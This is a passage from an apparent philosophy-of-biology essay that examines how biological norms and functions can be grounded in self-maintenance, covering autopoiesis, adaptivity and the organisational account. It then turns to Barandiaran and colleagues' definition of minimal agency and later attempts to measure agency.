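Mules are the opposite case. A mule is the offspring of a donkey and a horse, is almost always sterile, and usually does nothing for the reproduction of its relatives. If its goal is fitness, whether inclusive or not, hardly anything it does can bring it closer to that goal, and it would do no worse by starving than by eating. Its parts still have their functions, because it inherited its heart and its appetite from ancestors in which they worked. On the selected-effects account, something is therefore wrong with a mule that will not eat,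 but the reason is what eating did for horses and donkeys in the past rather than the mule's need to eat to stay alive now.

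## Norms set by self-maintenance, 1972 to 2011

A mule has a reason to eat because it will die if it doesn't. From the 1970s on, some biologists and philosophers tried to base an organism's norms on such facts about how it maintains itself now, rather than on facts about its ancestors. Jonas had already traced goals to metabolism, but he did not specify what organisation a thing needs in order to have goals. Two Chilean biologists defined that organisation, although they did not think it had anything to do with purpose.

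### A cell that makes its own boundary

In Santiago in the early 1970s, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela wanted to say what makes a system alive without listing typical properties such as growth and movement. In a 1972 book, they proposed autopoiesis, a word Maturana coined from the Greek for "self" and "production". In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) define an autopoietic system as a network of processes that build and break down components. These components continuously regenerate the network that produces them and make the system a distinct unit in its surroundings.

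A bacterium fits this definition. Its enzymes break down sugar, and the cell uses the energy and material to make more enzymes and the fatty molecules of its membrane. The membrane in turn keeps the enzymes and their raw materials close enough together for these reactions to continue, including the ones that repair the membrane. A car factory is also a network of production processes, but it doesn't fit the definition because it produces cars rather than itself.

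The definition works less well for larger organisms. Weber and Varela concede that a many-celled organism is not an autopoietic unit, although its cells are. They hold that its nervous system unifies it as an individual, which leaves it unclear what unifies a tree, since trees have no nervous system.

Maturana and Varela called living systems purposeless machines. They held that purposes belong to an observer's description of the system in a wider setting and play no part in how the system works. An observer may say that a bacterium drifting towards sugar is looking for food, but each reaction inside the cell depends only on the molecules present at that moment, and a complete account of the network of reactions would include neither food nor the future. Their position was stricter than Pittendrigh's, which had kept end-directedness under a new name.

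### Why purpose came back

Thirty years later, Varela changed his mind. *Life after Kant*, written with the biologist and philosopher Andreas Weber and published after Varela's death in 2001, argues that an autopoietic system has purposes of its own. One reason it gives is that biologists keep explaining things by purposes while insisting that they speak only "as if" organisms had them. Another is that biology had plenty to say about genes and physiological processes but no developed concept of the organism that unites them.

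In their main argument, Weber and Varela apply Jonas's view of metabolism to the autopoietic cell. The cell produces itself as an individual and ceases to exist if that production stops. Events around it can help or hinder this production, so they matter to the cell in a way they do not matter to a stone. Weber and Varela conclude that the cell's basic purpose is to maintain its own identity, and from this they derive a further purpose, making sense of its surroundings. They distinguish the cell's environment, which is the physical influences that reach it, from its world, which is those influences as they affect its survival. Sucrose, for example, has the same chemical structure whether or not any bacteria are present, but it is food only for a cell that can metabolize it.

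The point about sucrose is correct but modest. A substance is food only in relation to an organism, just as it is soluble only in relation to a liquid, and a chemist can accept both facts without mentioning purposes. Weber and Varela go much further and attribute a subjective point of view to even the simplest cells. They rely on Jonas's argument that people recognise striving in other organisms because they know it in themselves, which the philosophers Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward have criticised as anthropomorphism. Another problem is that *Life after Kant* describes the same network of reactions as the 1972 book, which had called it purposeless. The new conclusion therefore rests on a different interpretation of the network, not on any discovery about cells.

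### Doing better or worse while still alive

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo accepted in 2005 that self-production, or autopoiesis, could ground norms, but argued that it was not enough by itself. Autopoiesis is all-or-nothing, since a cell either keeps its network of production going or disintegrates. A well-fed bacterium and one that is an hour from starving are both autopoietic, and the definition does not make the starving one worse off. Nor does it make swimming towards sugar better than swimming away, as long as the bacterium survives either way. It therefore cannot account for illness, fatigue or danger.

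An observer can measure how far an animal is from the limits of Ashby's region of survival, but Barandiaran and Egbert point out that the basic norm in models of this kind is simply not to cross those limits. A cell with a large reserve may also survive a famine without responding to it. Di Paolo held that states are better or worse for a system only if the system itself responds to the difference, a capacity he called adaptivity.

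He defines adaptivity as a system's capacity, in some circumstances, to regulate its own states and its relation to the environment, as a cell does when it slows its metabolism or swims elsewhere. This capacity may sometimes be absent or fail. The regulation must work when the system comes close enough to the limit of viability, but may be idle when the limit is far away. Near the limit, the system distinguishes tendencies that would take it closer from those that would take it further away, and it weakens or reverses the dangerous ones. This prevents it from reaching the limit while still heading outwards.

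Suppose that a cell's energy reserve, *E*, must stay above 20 units, and that it stands at 50 and falls by 2 units an hour. If the cell does nothing, *E* reaches the limit after 15 hours. Now suppose that the cell halves its consumption when *E* has fallen to 40, with ten hours left. This weakens the dangerous tendency but does not satisfy the last clause, because it only delays the crossing: *E* still falls by 1 unit an hour and reaches 20 after another 20 hours.

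The cell could satisfy it by finding sugar, so that *E* begins to rise. It could also keep reducing its consumption as the limit approaches. If the hourly loss is always a tenth of the remaining distance to the limit, then

d*E*/d*t* = −0.1(*E* − 20).

The loss is 2 units an hour when *E* is 40, 1 unit when *E* is 30 and 0.2 units when *E* is 22. The reserve approaches 20 but does not fall below it. Dormant spores come close to cutting their losses this far, but an active cell cannot do so for long and will normally have to find food.

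Under the definition of adaptivity, a cell can do badly without dying. A falling reserve of 30 units is worse for it than a rising reserve of 30, and the cell itself responds differently to the two. It can also regulate too late, or in the wrong direction, and still recover. The definition gives no measure of how much worse one state is than another. Barandiaran and Egbert later tried to provide one with a simulated cell.

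Adaptivity does not replace self-production, however. A thermostat also detects whether the temperature is falling or rising and responds, but it will not cease to exist if the room gets cold. The cell's limit matters because the cell cannot survive beyond it.

It is less clear whether *E. coli* meets the definition when it swims towards sugar. The cell compares concentrations outside itself, and these can rise while its reserve falls, as when it swims towards D-fucose, which it cannot use as food. Its swimming counteracts starvation only because it can usually feed on the chemicals that attract it. Natural selection produced that correlation. A theorist can still say that the standard comes from the cell's present needs, but must appeal to its ancestry to explain why the behaviour meets that standard so often.

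### Why the heart ought to pump

Autopoiesis and adaptivity concern the whole organism. In 2002 the philosophers Wayne Christensen and Mark Bickhard used self-maintenance to explain the functions of its parts, and a group at the University of the Basque Country later developed the approach into what they called the organisational account. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) adopt Christensen and Bickhard's objection to the selected-effects account. If a heart's function depends only on what its ancestors' hearts did, stating that function provides no information about what the heart contributes to the body it is in. Yet biologists who say what a heart is for seem to be describing the animal they are studying.

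On the organisational account, the heart ought to pump because the organs that sustain it work only if it does. Heart muscle needs oxygen from the lungs and glucose from the gut, and neither reaches it unless blood is moving. The liver and kidneys need a supply of blood to keep its composition within limits the heart can tolerate. If the heart stops pumping, these organs soon fail and can no longer keep it alive.

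Mossio and colleagues turn this into a definition with three conditions. A part has a function if it helps maintain the organisation of a system, that organisation produces and maintains the part, and the system is differentiated, meaning that it produces distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways. The heart meets all three conditions by pumping. Making a sound is not one of its functions, because no other organ depends on the sound. An electronic pacemaker helps keep the patient alive, but the patient's body neither made it nor repairs it, so by these conditions it does not have the same kind of function.

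The definition revives Wright's idea that the heart is there because it pumps. Millikan had objected that a present fact cannot cause another fact at the same moment. The organisational account avoids this difficulty because the causal loop it describes takes time. The heart's beats over the last few minutes kept its own tissue alive, which is why the heart still exists. The leaking hose in Boorse's laboratory also persists because of its effects, but it has no such function, since it does not belong to an organisation that produces and maintains it.

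A stopped heart is a harder case for the organisational account. It no longer contributes to anything, so it seems to have lost its function, yet a doctor would say that it is failing to perform that function. Mossio and colleagues define functions for types of part, so a stopped heart is still held to the standard for hearts in general. But they then need to explain what makes it a heart, whereas defenders of the selected-effects account can answer that it descends from earlier hearts. A weak heart is an easier case, because it may pump enough for a patient at rest but fail to respond when climbing stairs raises the body's demand. Some later versions of the organisational account count this failure to respond to the body's regulation as malfunction.

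### What a candle flame lacks

Differentiation is a separate condition because simple physical systems also maintain themselves. The heat from a candle flame keeps the temperature high enough for burning to continue, vaporises more wax, and sets up a current of air that brings in oxygen and carries away waste gases. Unlike a snowdrift, a flame helps to maintain the conditions it needs. Mossio and colleagues call this circular dependence between a system's activity and its existence "organisational closure", and they also find it in hurricanes.

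They hold that closure is enough for goals and norms, but not for functions. The many substances in a flame all contribute to one overall pattern, which alone maintains the burning. A bacterium, unlike a flame, builds separate parts to do separate jobs. Its membrane keeps the concentrations inside the cell suitable for its reactions, while its DNA serves as a template for proteins, which decay quickly and need constant replacement. A biologist can ask what the membrane is for and get a different answer than for the DNA.

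Critics have replied that the flame also looks differentiated when described closely enough. It produces a pool of melted wax that feeds the wick and a current of air that supplies oxygen. If the number of parts depends on how finely one describes the system, it is not an objective fact that the flame has no functions.

Corti (2022), in *The 'Is' and the 'Ought' of the Animal Organism*, summarises a later version of the account that defines closure more strictly. It counts only constraints, which are things that influence a process without being changed by it over the period in question. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction and comes out unchanged. When it decays, other reactions replace it, and those reactions also depend on enzymes. Closure requires a set of constraints that depend on one another in this way. Melted wax does not count as a constraint on burning, because the flame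 consumes it. The current of air is harder to rule out, since it persists while the oxygen it carries is used up.

The flame is a more serious problem for the question of norms. If closure is enough for a norm, as Mossio and colleagues claimed in 2009, then a flame ought to stay hot for the same reason that an organism ought to stay alive. Yet few people would say that it is bad for a flame to be blown out. Differentiation does not obviously help, because it is unclear why a system with several parts should have more at stake than a system with one. Adaptivity is more promising, because a flame that is running out of wax shrinks but does not respond to the shortage in a way that tends to bring it more wax.

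### Offspring as part of the system

Reproduction is the hardest case for any account based on self-maintenance. A man's semen does nothing to keep him alive, and making it uses material and energy. If a part's function is what it contributes to the system that maintains it, then semen appears to have no function. But fertilising eggs is as clear an example of a function as pumping blood. Salmon eggs are a more extreme case, because producing them helps to kill the fish.

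*Biological organization and cross-generation functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) discusses several attempts to solve the problem. Gerhard Schlosser in 1998 and Peter McLaughlin in 2001 had suggested that a part has a function if its effects lead to more parts of the same type, in the same organism or in another. A heart's pumping keeps that same heart in existence. Semen fertilises an egg, which may grow into a male that produces semen. Saborido and colleagues object that, because a tumour also promotes its own growth, this account might have to give a function to cancerous traits, whereas an account based on maintaining the whole organism would not.

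In 2006 the philosopher Craig Delancey argued that Schlosser's definition obscured an important difference. A heart's pumping helps keep that same heart in existence, whereas semen that fertilises an egg leads to a part of the same type in a different organism. Delancey proposed two separately defined kinds of function, one for parts that sustain themselves and one for parts that lead to new instances of their type. His proposal easily gives semen a function, but it means that self-maintenance in the individual no longer explains all biological functions.

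Saborido and colleagues prefer to keep one definition and extend the system to which it applies. On their account, an organisation must maintain itself, but it need not do so within a single organism. A caterpillar that becomes a butterfly remains one self-maintaining system, although almost everything about its body changes. A parent and its offspring can likewise form a system that lasts longer than either, in which the parent's activity helps to establish the organisation that continues in the offspring. This larger system produces semen, which helps maintain the system, so the function of semen has the same basis as the heart's.

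Mossio and Gaëlle Pontarotti later extended the idea to heredity in *Conserving Functions across Generations*. They define heredity as the conservation of functional parts from one generation to the next, and these parts need not be genes. An egg cell, for example, passes on a working membrane and enzymes as well as DNA.

The philosophers Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argue that any plausible solution of this sort turns the organisational account into a historical one. Sperm cells show why. Nearly all of them die without fertilising an egg, and even a successful one has its function before it reaches the egg. Its function must therefore depend on what earlier sperm did, since they fertilised the eggs that led to the man who produced this one, and not on its own contribution to the larger system. But that explains a part's function by the past effects of other parts of its type, as Millikan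 does, so Christensen and Bickhard's complaint against selected effects would also apply to the organisational account. Artiga and Martínez think the conclusion extends beyond reproduction to functions in general.

They seem to be right about sperm. For the heart, the relevant history may be only a few minutes long and consist entirely of what this heart has done. The organisational account may therefore be historical, but unlike the selected-effects account, it does not require selection. If every member of a population had the same useful trait and no variant had ever competed with it, the trait could still have an organisational function. Similarly, the parts of the accidental copy of a bacterium could acquire functions as soon as they had helped to sustain the cell, before any selection among its descendants.

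Extending the system to include offspring also weakens the claim that the norm belongs to the individual organism. When a salmon spawns and dies, the system of parent and offspring has maintained itself, but the salmon has not. Self-maintenance was originally attractive because its standard belonged to the individual organism, unlike one drawn from its lineage. Saborido and colleagues give up some of that advantage to bring reproduction into the account.

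### Whether staying alive is the only value

Weber and Varela's article also influenced enactive theory, an approach to the mind that holds that living beings bring forth a meaningful world through their own activity. Barrett argues in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory* that this tradition uses an ambiguous notion of value. When its proponents define value precisely, it only rules out states that threaten the system's existence and does not rank the many states in which the system can survive. Yet they also use value to explain growth, creativity and enjoyment, which involve more than avoiding death.

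Barrett traces the narrow notion to *The Embodied Mind*, the 1991 book by Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch that founded enactive theory. The book denied that organisms have an optimal way to behave and held that they need only remain viable. *Life after Kant* then described self-maintenance as self-affirmation, which sounds like a positive value, but it did not make clear whether the older restriction still applied. Barrett argues that Di Paolo's adaptivity does not resolve the matter, because an adaptive system aims only to restore itself when it is in danger, and becomes something better only by luck. Barrett adds that, by Di Paolo's definition, whatever a system does in the neutral region far from its limits does not seem to count as behaviour.

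Barrett thinks that if enactive theorists added positive norms, these would conflict with autonomy. If a system ought to become more than it now is, the standard would seem to have to come from outside its present organisation.

Considering risk solves part of the problem. A bacterium with a reserve of 80 units and a limit of 20 can last 30 hours without food if it uses 2 units an hour, while one with 60 units can last only 20 hours. More sugar is better even for a well-fed cell because it protects the cell against a future shortage. But this explanation goes beyond Di Paolo's definition, which requires a response only near the limit, and it implies that things are good only as protection against future risks. It might explain why play is useful to a young animal, if play develops skills the animal will need later, but not why play should be good in itself.

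Di Paolo, Marieke Rohde and Hanne De Jaegher suggested in 2010 that one organism may contain several self-maintaining identities, so that something could be good or bad for a pattern of activity as well as for the body. Barrett agrees that this considerably enriches the account, but his objection would still apply to each identity, because its basic value would be its own persistence.

### How much of an "ought" the account provides

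Corti reports that proponents of the organisational account claim to have found norms in nature that do not depend on an observer. Much of what they say supports this. It is a physiological fact that the heart's pumping sustains the body and that the body sustains the heart. The account also explains why a biologist should judge the heart by its contribution to survival and not by other effects, such as the noise it makes. Without that contribution, neither the heart nor the body would exist.

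But on this account, "the heart ought to pump" means that the heart must pump if the body is to go on existing. Hume could have accepted this, because it states only what the body's existence depends on. It is equally true that a flame must stay hot if it is to go on burning. Concluding that the heart ought to pump, without any "if", requires the further premise that it is good for the body to go on existing.

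McLaughlin supplies that premise by defining an organism's good. In a passage that Saborido and colleagues quote, he argues that if an organism's characteristic activity is to reproduce itself, then what is good for that activity is good for the organism. He accepts that a non-organic self-reproducing system could also have a good. His position is consistent, but it equates an organism's good with its persistence without showing that persistence is good for it. Someone who doubts that anything is at stake for a bacterium will also doubt that the two are the same. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* reports that proponents often cite Kant as a forerunner. He had avoided this difficulty by treating natural purpose only as a guide for investigators.

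The account therefore explains in natural terms what a system ought to do if it is to continue existing. Adaptivity adds that some systems act to meet that condition. Unlike a flame, a bacterium responds to changes that normally affect its survival, and its response can fail. So a biologist can justifiably say that a search for food went badly, as long as "badly" means badly for the cell's chances of continuing to exist.

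Moosavi's *From Biological Functions to Natural Goodness* uses the organisational account to defend a form of ethics derived from Aristotle, in which moral goodness is an instance of a natural goodness also found in plants and animals. Critics had objected that modern biology has no place for functions based on an organism's flourishing, and Moosavi argues that the organisational account provides such functions. Even if this is right, there is still a large step from functions to morality. The liver fluke that makes an ant climb to the top of a blade of grass also has parts that maintain it and one another. By the standard of its own organisation, things go well for the fluke when a sheep eats the ant, but this gives nobody a moral reason to help it.

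## The 2009 definition of minimal agency

When a mother cat keeps her kitten warm in winter, the kitten does well by the norms of its own body, but the mother does the warming. Self-maintenance may explain why warmth is good for the kitten, but an agent also has to do something. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran and colleagues joined the account of norms to an account of action. They wrote for researchers who study behaviour by building robots and computer simulations, and who mostly used the word "agent" without defining it. It was unclear, for example, whether a Khepera, a small wheeled research robot, is an agent just because it can move around an arena.

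### What earlier definitions left undefined

Researchers proposed many definitions of an agent in the 1990s, most of them in artificial intelligence and robotics. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook defined an agent as anything that "can be viewed as" perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. The computer scientist Pattie Maes defined it as a system that tries to fulfil a set of goals in a complex, changing environment. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser reviewed many such definitions in 1996 and settled on a system that senses and acts on its environment over time in pursuit of its own agenda. The biologist Stuart Kauffman later required only that a system be able to act on its own behalf.

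Barandiaran and colleagues object that these definitions rely on words that need explaining as much as "agent" does. To know whether a thermostat is an agent by Russell and Norvig's definition, one must first decide whether a metal strip that bends in the heat is perceiving, and whether closing a switch is acting. An account of agency cannot take action for granted, because agency and action need explaining together.

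They kept only what these definitions have in common and described an agent as a system that does something by itself according to goals or norms. They drew three conditions from this description. The system must be an individual, distinct from its surroundings (individuality). It must be the active source of its interaction with them (interactional asymmetry). And it must regulate that interaction by its own norms (normativity). They hold that each condition is necessary and that the three together are sufficient, since they found it very hard to conceive of a system that meets all three and is not an agent. Because this argument relies on the ordinary use of words such as "action", they offered the result as a proposal that later experiments and models might force them to revise.

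### Who draws the boundary

An observer can draw a boundary around anything. A table, a pen, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because somebody works there. Nothing in these objects binds them together or separates them from the rest of the office. Physical forces hold a planetary system together, but what counts as part of it is still a matter of convention. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, people usually call robots agents on similar grounds, because a robot's parts form a single moving body and the robot performs well by a standard that its designer or an observer finds useful.

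*Defining Agency* extends Jonas's regress argument about identity to agents in general. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer, also an agent, would need another, and so on. The paper concludes that an agent must define its own identity as an individual and, in doing so, define an environment in which it acts.

The regress shows only that at least one agent must have a boundary that no other agent drew. Human beings might be such agents and might draw the boundaries of all the others, including bacteria. Ruling this out requires assuming that agency is the same sort of thing in people and in bacteria, which a general definition is supposed to establish. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) repeats the regress argument but observes that many later models still describe agents from the outside.

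### Gliding, diving and falling

Interactional asymmetry is hard to define because physical interaction runs both ways. The water pushes on a swimming bacterium as hard as the bacterium pushes on the water, yet people describe only the bacterium as doing something.

One proposal, which Kauffman and the Basque researchers Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno had developed, uses energy to distinguish what a system does from what happens to it. A cell captures energy from some reactions and uses it to drive others that would not happen spontaneously, such as pumping ions out through its membrane. On this view, the cell acts when it pumps ions, but not when water floods in and bursts it. Barandiaran and colleagues reply with the example of a gliding bird. The wind supplies nearly all the energy, and the bird steers with tiny movements of its wings. Gliding towards a target is surely something the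 bird does, but it hardly counts as an action by the energy test.

Another proposal uses statistics to identify the source of an interaction. If changes inside a system regularly precede and predict changes around it, the system may be the source. The usual measures assume that the statistical pattern stays constant over time and that the interactions are close to linear, which often isn't true. They are also poorly suited to distinguishing a person who dives off a cliff into the sea from one who falls off beside her. Once both are in the air, gravity and air resistance affect them in the same way. They differ in the split second before they leave the rock, and a statistical measure would probably miss that difference without a large sample of almost identical dives and falls.

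Barandiaran and colleagues therefore give up on finding the cause of the interaction and ask who changes its conditions. They write this as three equations:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*; *T*), where *p* belongs to *Q*

Here *S* is the state of the agent, *E* is the state of the environment and *t* is time. *F* and *G* are the rules that give each state's rate of change, which depends on both states. *Q* is the set of conditions and constraints under which the agent and environment interact, including some inside each of them. The parameter *p* stands for some of those conditions, and Δ*p* is a change in them. *H* is the rule by which the agent's state produces that change over the time interval *T*.

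The first two equations treat agent and environment alike, but in the third, the change in *p* depends on the agent's state and not on the environment's. Before the dive, the diver interacts with solid ground. Her muscle movements, which are changes in *S*, then replace this interaction with free fall. The effect also depends on the rest of *Q*, since the same leap in a field would only bring her back down on the grass.

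The equations can also describe the bird. Suppose the air pushes on it with a force *pv*², where *v* is the speed of the air over its wings and *p* depends on how it holds them. If a slight turn of the wings raises *p* by half, the force also rises by half, although the bird has spent hardly any energy. A gust might sometimes turn the wings too, and the condition allows for this. It requires only that the agent can sometimes change the coupling in some ways, and that the environment typically doesn't do the same.

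The wings also illustrate a doubt that Barandiaran and colleagues raise about their own equations. The angle of the wings could be a parameter of the coupling, but a modeller could just as well include it in the bird's state, *S*. The third equation would then become part of the first, leaving only the two symmetrical equations. They argue that some constraints, such as the diver's relation to the cliff edge, cannot easily be handled this way. But they concede that the choice between parameter and variable is often up to the modeller, and they call for a more principled account of asymmetry.

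### Five interactions, one agent

A person with Parkinson's disease produces the tremor in her own hand, but people do not regard it as something she does. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that the tremor lacks a norm. A system modulates its coupling with the environment whenever it changes the coupling's conditions, but regulates the coupling only if it makes the change to satisfy a norm. The norm must also be intrinsic. They apply the three conditions to five cases.

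| Interaction | Is the system an individual? | Is it the active source? | Does the interaction meet a norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No, the container sets its limits | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes, it produces and maintains itself | No, its organisation does not drive the flow | Yes, if the flow benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinsonian tremor | Yes | Yes, the movement comes from her body | No, no internal norm directs it | No |
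| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No, the mother drives the interaction | Yes, its temperature stays within the limits for survival | No |
| Bacterium swimming along a chemical gradient in a way that depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes, the regulation serves self-maintenance | Yes |

These verdicts apply to particular interactions, so the kitten would be an agent if it crawled towards its mother, and the person with Parkinson's disease would be one if she reached for a glass. The table has no case that fails only the individuality condition, because the other two conditions make little sense without an individual to apply to.

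Barandiaran and colleagues' verdict on the tremor is open to doubt. They count the person as the active source partly because her body supplies the energy, although they had rejected energy as the test of asymmetry. They also hold that an agent acts as a whole and not because an isolated part drives it. Abnormal activity in particular brain circuits causes the tremor, so by that requirement the tremor should fail asymmetry as well as normativity. It would still not be an action, but it would no longer show that normativity is a separate condition from asymmetry.

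Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, keeps the example, adds epileptic attacks and renames the condition "causal asymmetry". He writes that such movements arise within the body but cannot be attributed to the individual as an agent. This leaves unclear whether the movements lack a norm or do not come from the whole individual.

### An organisation that produces all three properties

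The three conditions work as a checklist. Barandiaran and colleagues also wanted to specify a kind of organisation that would produce the three properties by itself, and they call this a generative definition. In the version below, *S* and *E* stand for the system and the environment themselves, not their states. A system *S* is an agent for a particular coupling *C* with an environment *E* if and only if it meets two requirements:

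1. *S* is an open autonomous system in *E*.
   - *S* is a network in which every process depends on at least one other process and enables at least one other. Any process isolated from the network would tend to run down.
   - *E* consists of the processes outside *S* that can affect *S* and that *S* affects.
   - *S* depends on certain conditions, which *S* itself specifies and which depend in turn on *E*.
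2. *S* modulates *C* adaptively.
   - To modulate *C* is to alter the constraints that determine it, in a way that depends on *S*.
   - The modulation is adaptive if the change in *C* contributes to maintaining some of the processes that constitute *S*.

A simplified cell that Barandiaran describes in the 2025 article shows how the conditions follow. The cell contains three kinds of molecule, A, B and C. It takes in food, F, gives off waste, W, and makes a molecule, M, that forms its membrane:

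A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

One turn of this cycle uses one A and one food molecule and produces two As, one waste molecule and one membrane molecule. Each reaction needs something that another produces, so none would continue for long by itself. The reactions and the membrane that encloses them therefore form one network, which gives the cell its individuality. The cell depends on its food source, but the source is outside the network because it does not depend on the cell. These dependencies determine the network's boundary, regardless of anyone's interests.

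Normativity follows from the rates at which the processes must run. If B yields M too slowly, the membrane decays faster than the cell can repair it. The cell may burst if food enters too fast, and the cycle runs down if food enters too slowly. The cell's own organisation sets these limits, and the cell can fail to stay within them.

The cell is an individual with norms but not yet an agent. If only the concentration of food outside determined how fast food entered, the process would resemble passive osmosis. The cell becomes an agent if its own state changes the membrane's permeability in a way that helps keep the cycle going. Permeability then corresponds to *p* in the coupling equations, and the cell counts as the source of the interaction because the change serves self-maintenance.

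The clause about the environment needs a small correction. Read literally, it excludes the Sun from a plant's environment, because the Sun affects the plant without being affected by it. The clause does include the light at the surface of a leaf, since the leaf absorbs it.

### Agency without life, and action without survival

The definition does not mention life. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that being alive is sufficient for agency, at least when an organism's circumstances require it to regulate its interactions, but not necessary. The processes in the network could be chemical reactions, tissues, patterns of brain activity, loops of sensing and moving, or social habits. Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno, like Wayne Christensen and Cliff Hooker, had tied this kind of autonomy to metabolism or biological organisation. *Defining Agency* uses the living cell as its clearest example but leaves open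 whether a habit, for instance, could have norms of its own. The definition only allowed for this possibility, which Barandiaran and colleagues described in 2009 as an almost unexplored area of research.

An action does not have to keep the whole system alive, because a change in the coupling is adaptive if it helps to maintain some of the processes that make up the system. A lizard that sheds its tail to escape a predator ends the processes in the tail but keeps the others going. Barandiaran and colleagues say that the system need not be in immediate danger, since a tension or imbalance is enough if the effort to correct it averts more direct threats.

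The clause is looser than Di Paolo's adaptivity, which concerned the limits beyond which the whole system ceases to exist. If a bacterium swims into a region containing sugar and a poison it cannot detect, the sugar sustains some of its reactions for a while, so the swim is adaptive by the definition even though the poison kills the cell. That may be the right result, since the swim was still an action. But the clause might also admit a tremor, since a tremor exercises the muscles and may help maintain them. *Defining Agency* also gives a shorter, slightly different version of the definition, which requires regulation according to norms set by the system's viability conditions. That version excludes the tremor more clearly.

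Taken literally, the clause also implies that a cell is not an agent when it fails. A bacterium that swims towards D-fucose gains no food from it, so the cell would be an agent when it finds food but not when D-fucose misleads it. Yet norms were supposed to explain how an agent can fail. The definition could instead require only that such modulations usually help. Barandiaran and colleagues come close to this when they write that an agent modulates its coupling "systematically and repeatedly". But "usually" raises Millikan's question of which conditions count, and her answer relied on the history of selection.

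### Reflexes, dams and tools

A person who touches a hot pan pulls her hand away before she feels any pain. A circuit through the spinal cord produces the movement without needing a command from the brain. The movement protects her body, but it is unclear whether it is her action. Barandiaran and colleagues list the reflex among their unsolved problems. They argue that regulation must come from the system as a whole. A subsystem that follows a fixed rule, whatever the agent's state, acts on the agent as an external constraint would. A simple reflex fits this description, so either it is not an action or the requirement is too strong.

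Many people would accept that a reflex is not an action, but the same reasoning casts doubt on the favourite example of an agent, a bacterium moving up a sugar gradient. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) treats this as a widely accepted case that satisfies the definition, but the table specifies swimming that depends on metabolism. In *E. coli*, as the attraction to D-fucose suggests, the signalling pathway that controls tumbling can work without any information about whether the cell is using the chemical as food. To the extent that this pathway follows the same rule in starving and well-fed cells, it resembles a reflex. Other forms of bacterial swimming do respond to the cell's metabolism, so a bacterium may be an agent in only some of its swimming.

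Barandiaran later defended the idea that a whole organisation can cause an action. When a cook sifts flour, the size of the sieve's holes explains which particles pass through, and tracking each particle would add little. He argues that an organism's organisation likewise selects among the small fluctuations of its parts, although the organisation and the parts belong to the same system, unlike the sieve and the flour. The comparison helps to show what causation by a whole might mean, but it does not distinguish an action from a reflex, because a spinal circuit also selects some movements over others.

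*Defining Agency* also asks whether tools, and features of the environment that repeatedly depend on an agent, should count as parts of it. A beaver's dam, for example, decays unless beavers repair it, and the beavers depend on the pond behind it for protection. Because each helps to maintain the other, the dam seems to belong to the same network as the beaver's organs. The dam could be excluded on the grounds that it may last for months without repair, while a heart without blood fails within minutes. The boundary would then be a matter of degree, and the definition does not say how quickly a process must run down to count as part of the system.

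### Turning the conditions into a measurement

Barandiaran and colleagues thought that an ideal definition would work almost automatically. A researcher would apply it to a mathematical model with unlabelled variables to identify the system and its norms, and to determine whether the system was an agent. They said that their own definition could not yet do this.

In 2018, Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia tried to develop a measure of agency in *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*. They objected that the 2009 definition requires identifying an individual before examining how it modulates its coupling, whereas in living systems both may happen at once. They also objected that someone must choose in advance which parameters the agent can change.

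Their measure uses integrated information (Φ), which comes from a theory of consciousness, but their model does not depend on any claim about consciousness. Roughly, Φ measures how much more a set of elements constrains its own past and future states as a whole than it would if it were cut in two at its weakest point. Researchers can calculate Φ for different sets of elements and take the set with the highest value to mark the boundary of an integrated system.

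The model has three units (a sensor, a motor and an environment), each in one of two states at every step. The environment influences the sensor, which influences the motor, which in turn influences the environment. An extra connection of strength *J* runs from the motor back to the sensor, which lets the agent alter the effect of its input. The three units together formed the most integrated set when *J* was low, but when it was high, the set contained only the sensor and motor, and the environment had almost no effect on them. At around *J* = 1.1, the most integrated set changed from moment to moment.

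Aguilera and colleagues suggest that an agent is a system that opens and closes its boundary in this way. Let ΔΦ be the value of Φ for the sensor and motor minus its value for all three units. Their measure of agency is

*A* = (average of |ΔΦ|) − |average of ΔΦ|.

If ΔΦ is always 0.1, both terms equal 0.1 and *A* is zero. If ΔΦ is 0.1 half the time and −0.1 the other half, the first term is still 0.1 but the second is zero, so *A* is 0.1.

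Aguilera and colleagues then used simulated evolution to produce agents that had to stay on whichever of two squares was lit. At each step, the light had a 1/32 chance of switching squares. The agents interacted with their world through connections of a fixed strength, and the researchers repeated the process for 36 strengths between 0.1 and 3.5. At most strengths, most of the best agents had *A* = 0. The main exception was at a strength of about 1, where most scored above zero. Aguilera and colleagues speculate that the task was solvable there but not trivial, because the agent had to filter a noisy signal.

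The measure can be used to calculate the boundary, and it allows the boundary to move, as it might when a person picks up a tool. However, it covers only individuality and asymmetry. The experimenters decided that light was good, and under the 2009 definition a target that comes only from outside does not give a system its own norm. A system could therefore have a high value of *A* and still fail the normativity condition. The boundary also still depends on the modeller, who chooses the units before the calculation begins.

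### Two organisms or one

Pregnancy is a hard case because it is unclear how many individuals there are. The philosopher Elselijn Kingma argues that a fetus is part of the mother's body rather than something contained in it. Biologists also disagree about when an embryo becomes an individual. According to one proposal, this happens only once its organs have formed and work together. In *Pregnant Agencies*, Martínez Quintero and De Jaegher (2020) respond by replacing individuality with individuation, a concept from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon. Individuation is the continuing process by which something becomes and remains an individual, so it can begin before the organism is complete.

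On their account, the process requires an organism to be open enough to take in the matter and energy it needs to produce itself, but closed enough that it doesn't dissolve into its surroundings. At an early stage, the embryo is a ball of 32 cells, each of which could still become any type of cell. Some of them then form an outer layer, a boundary that the embryo has produced itself.

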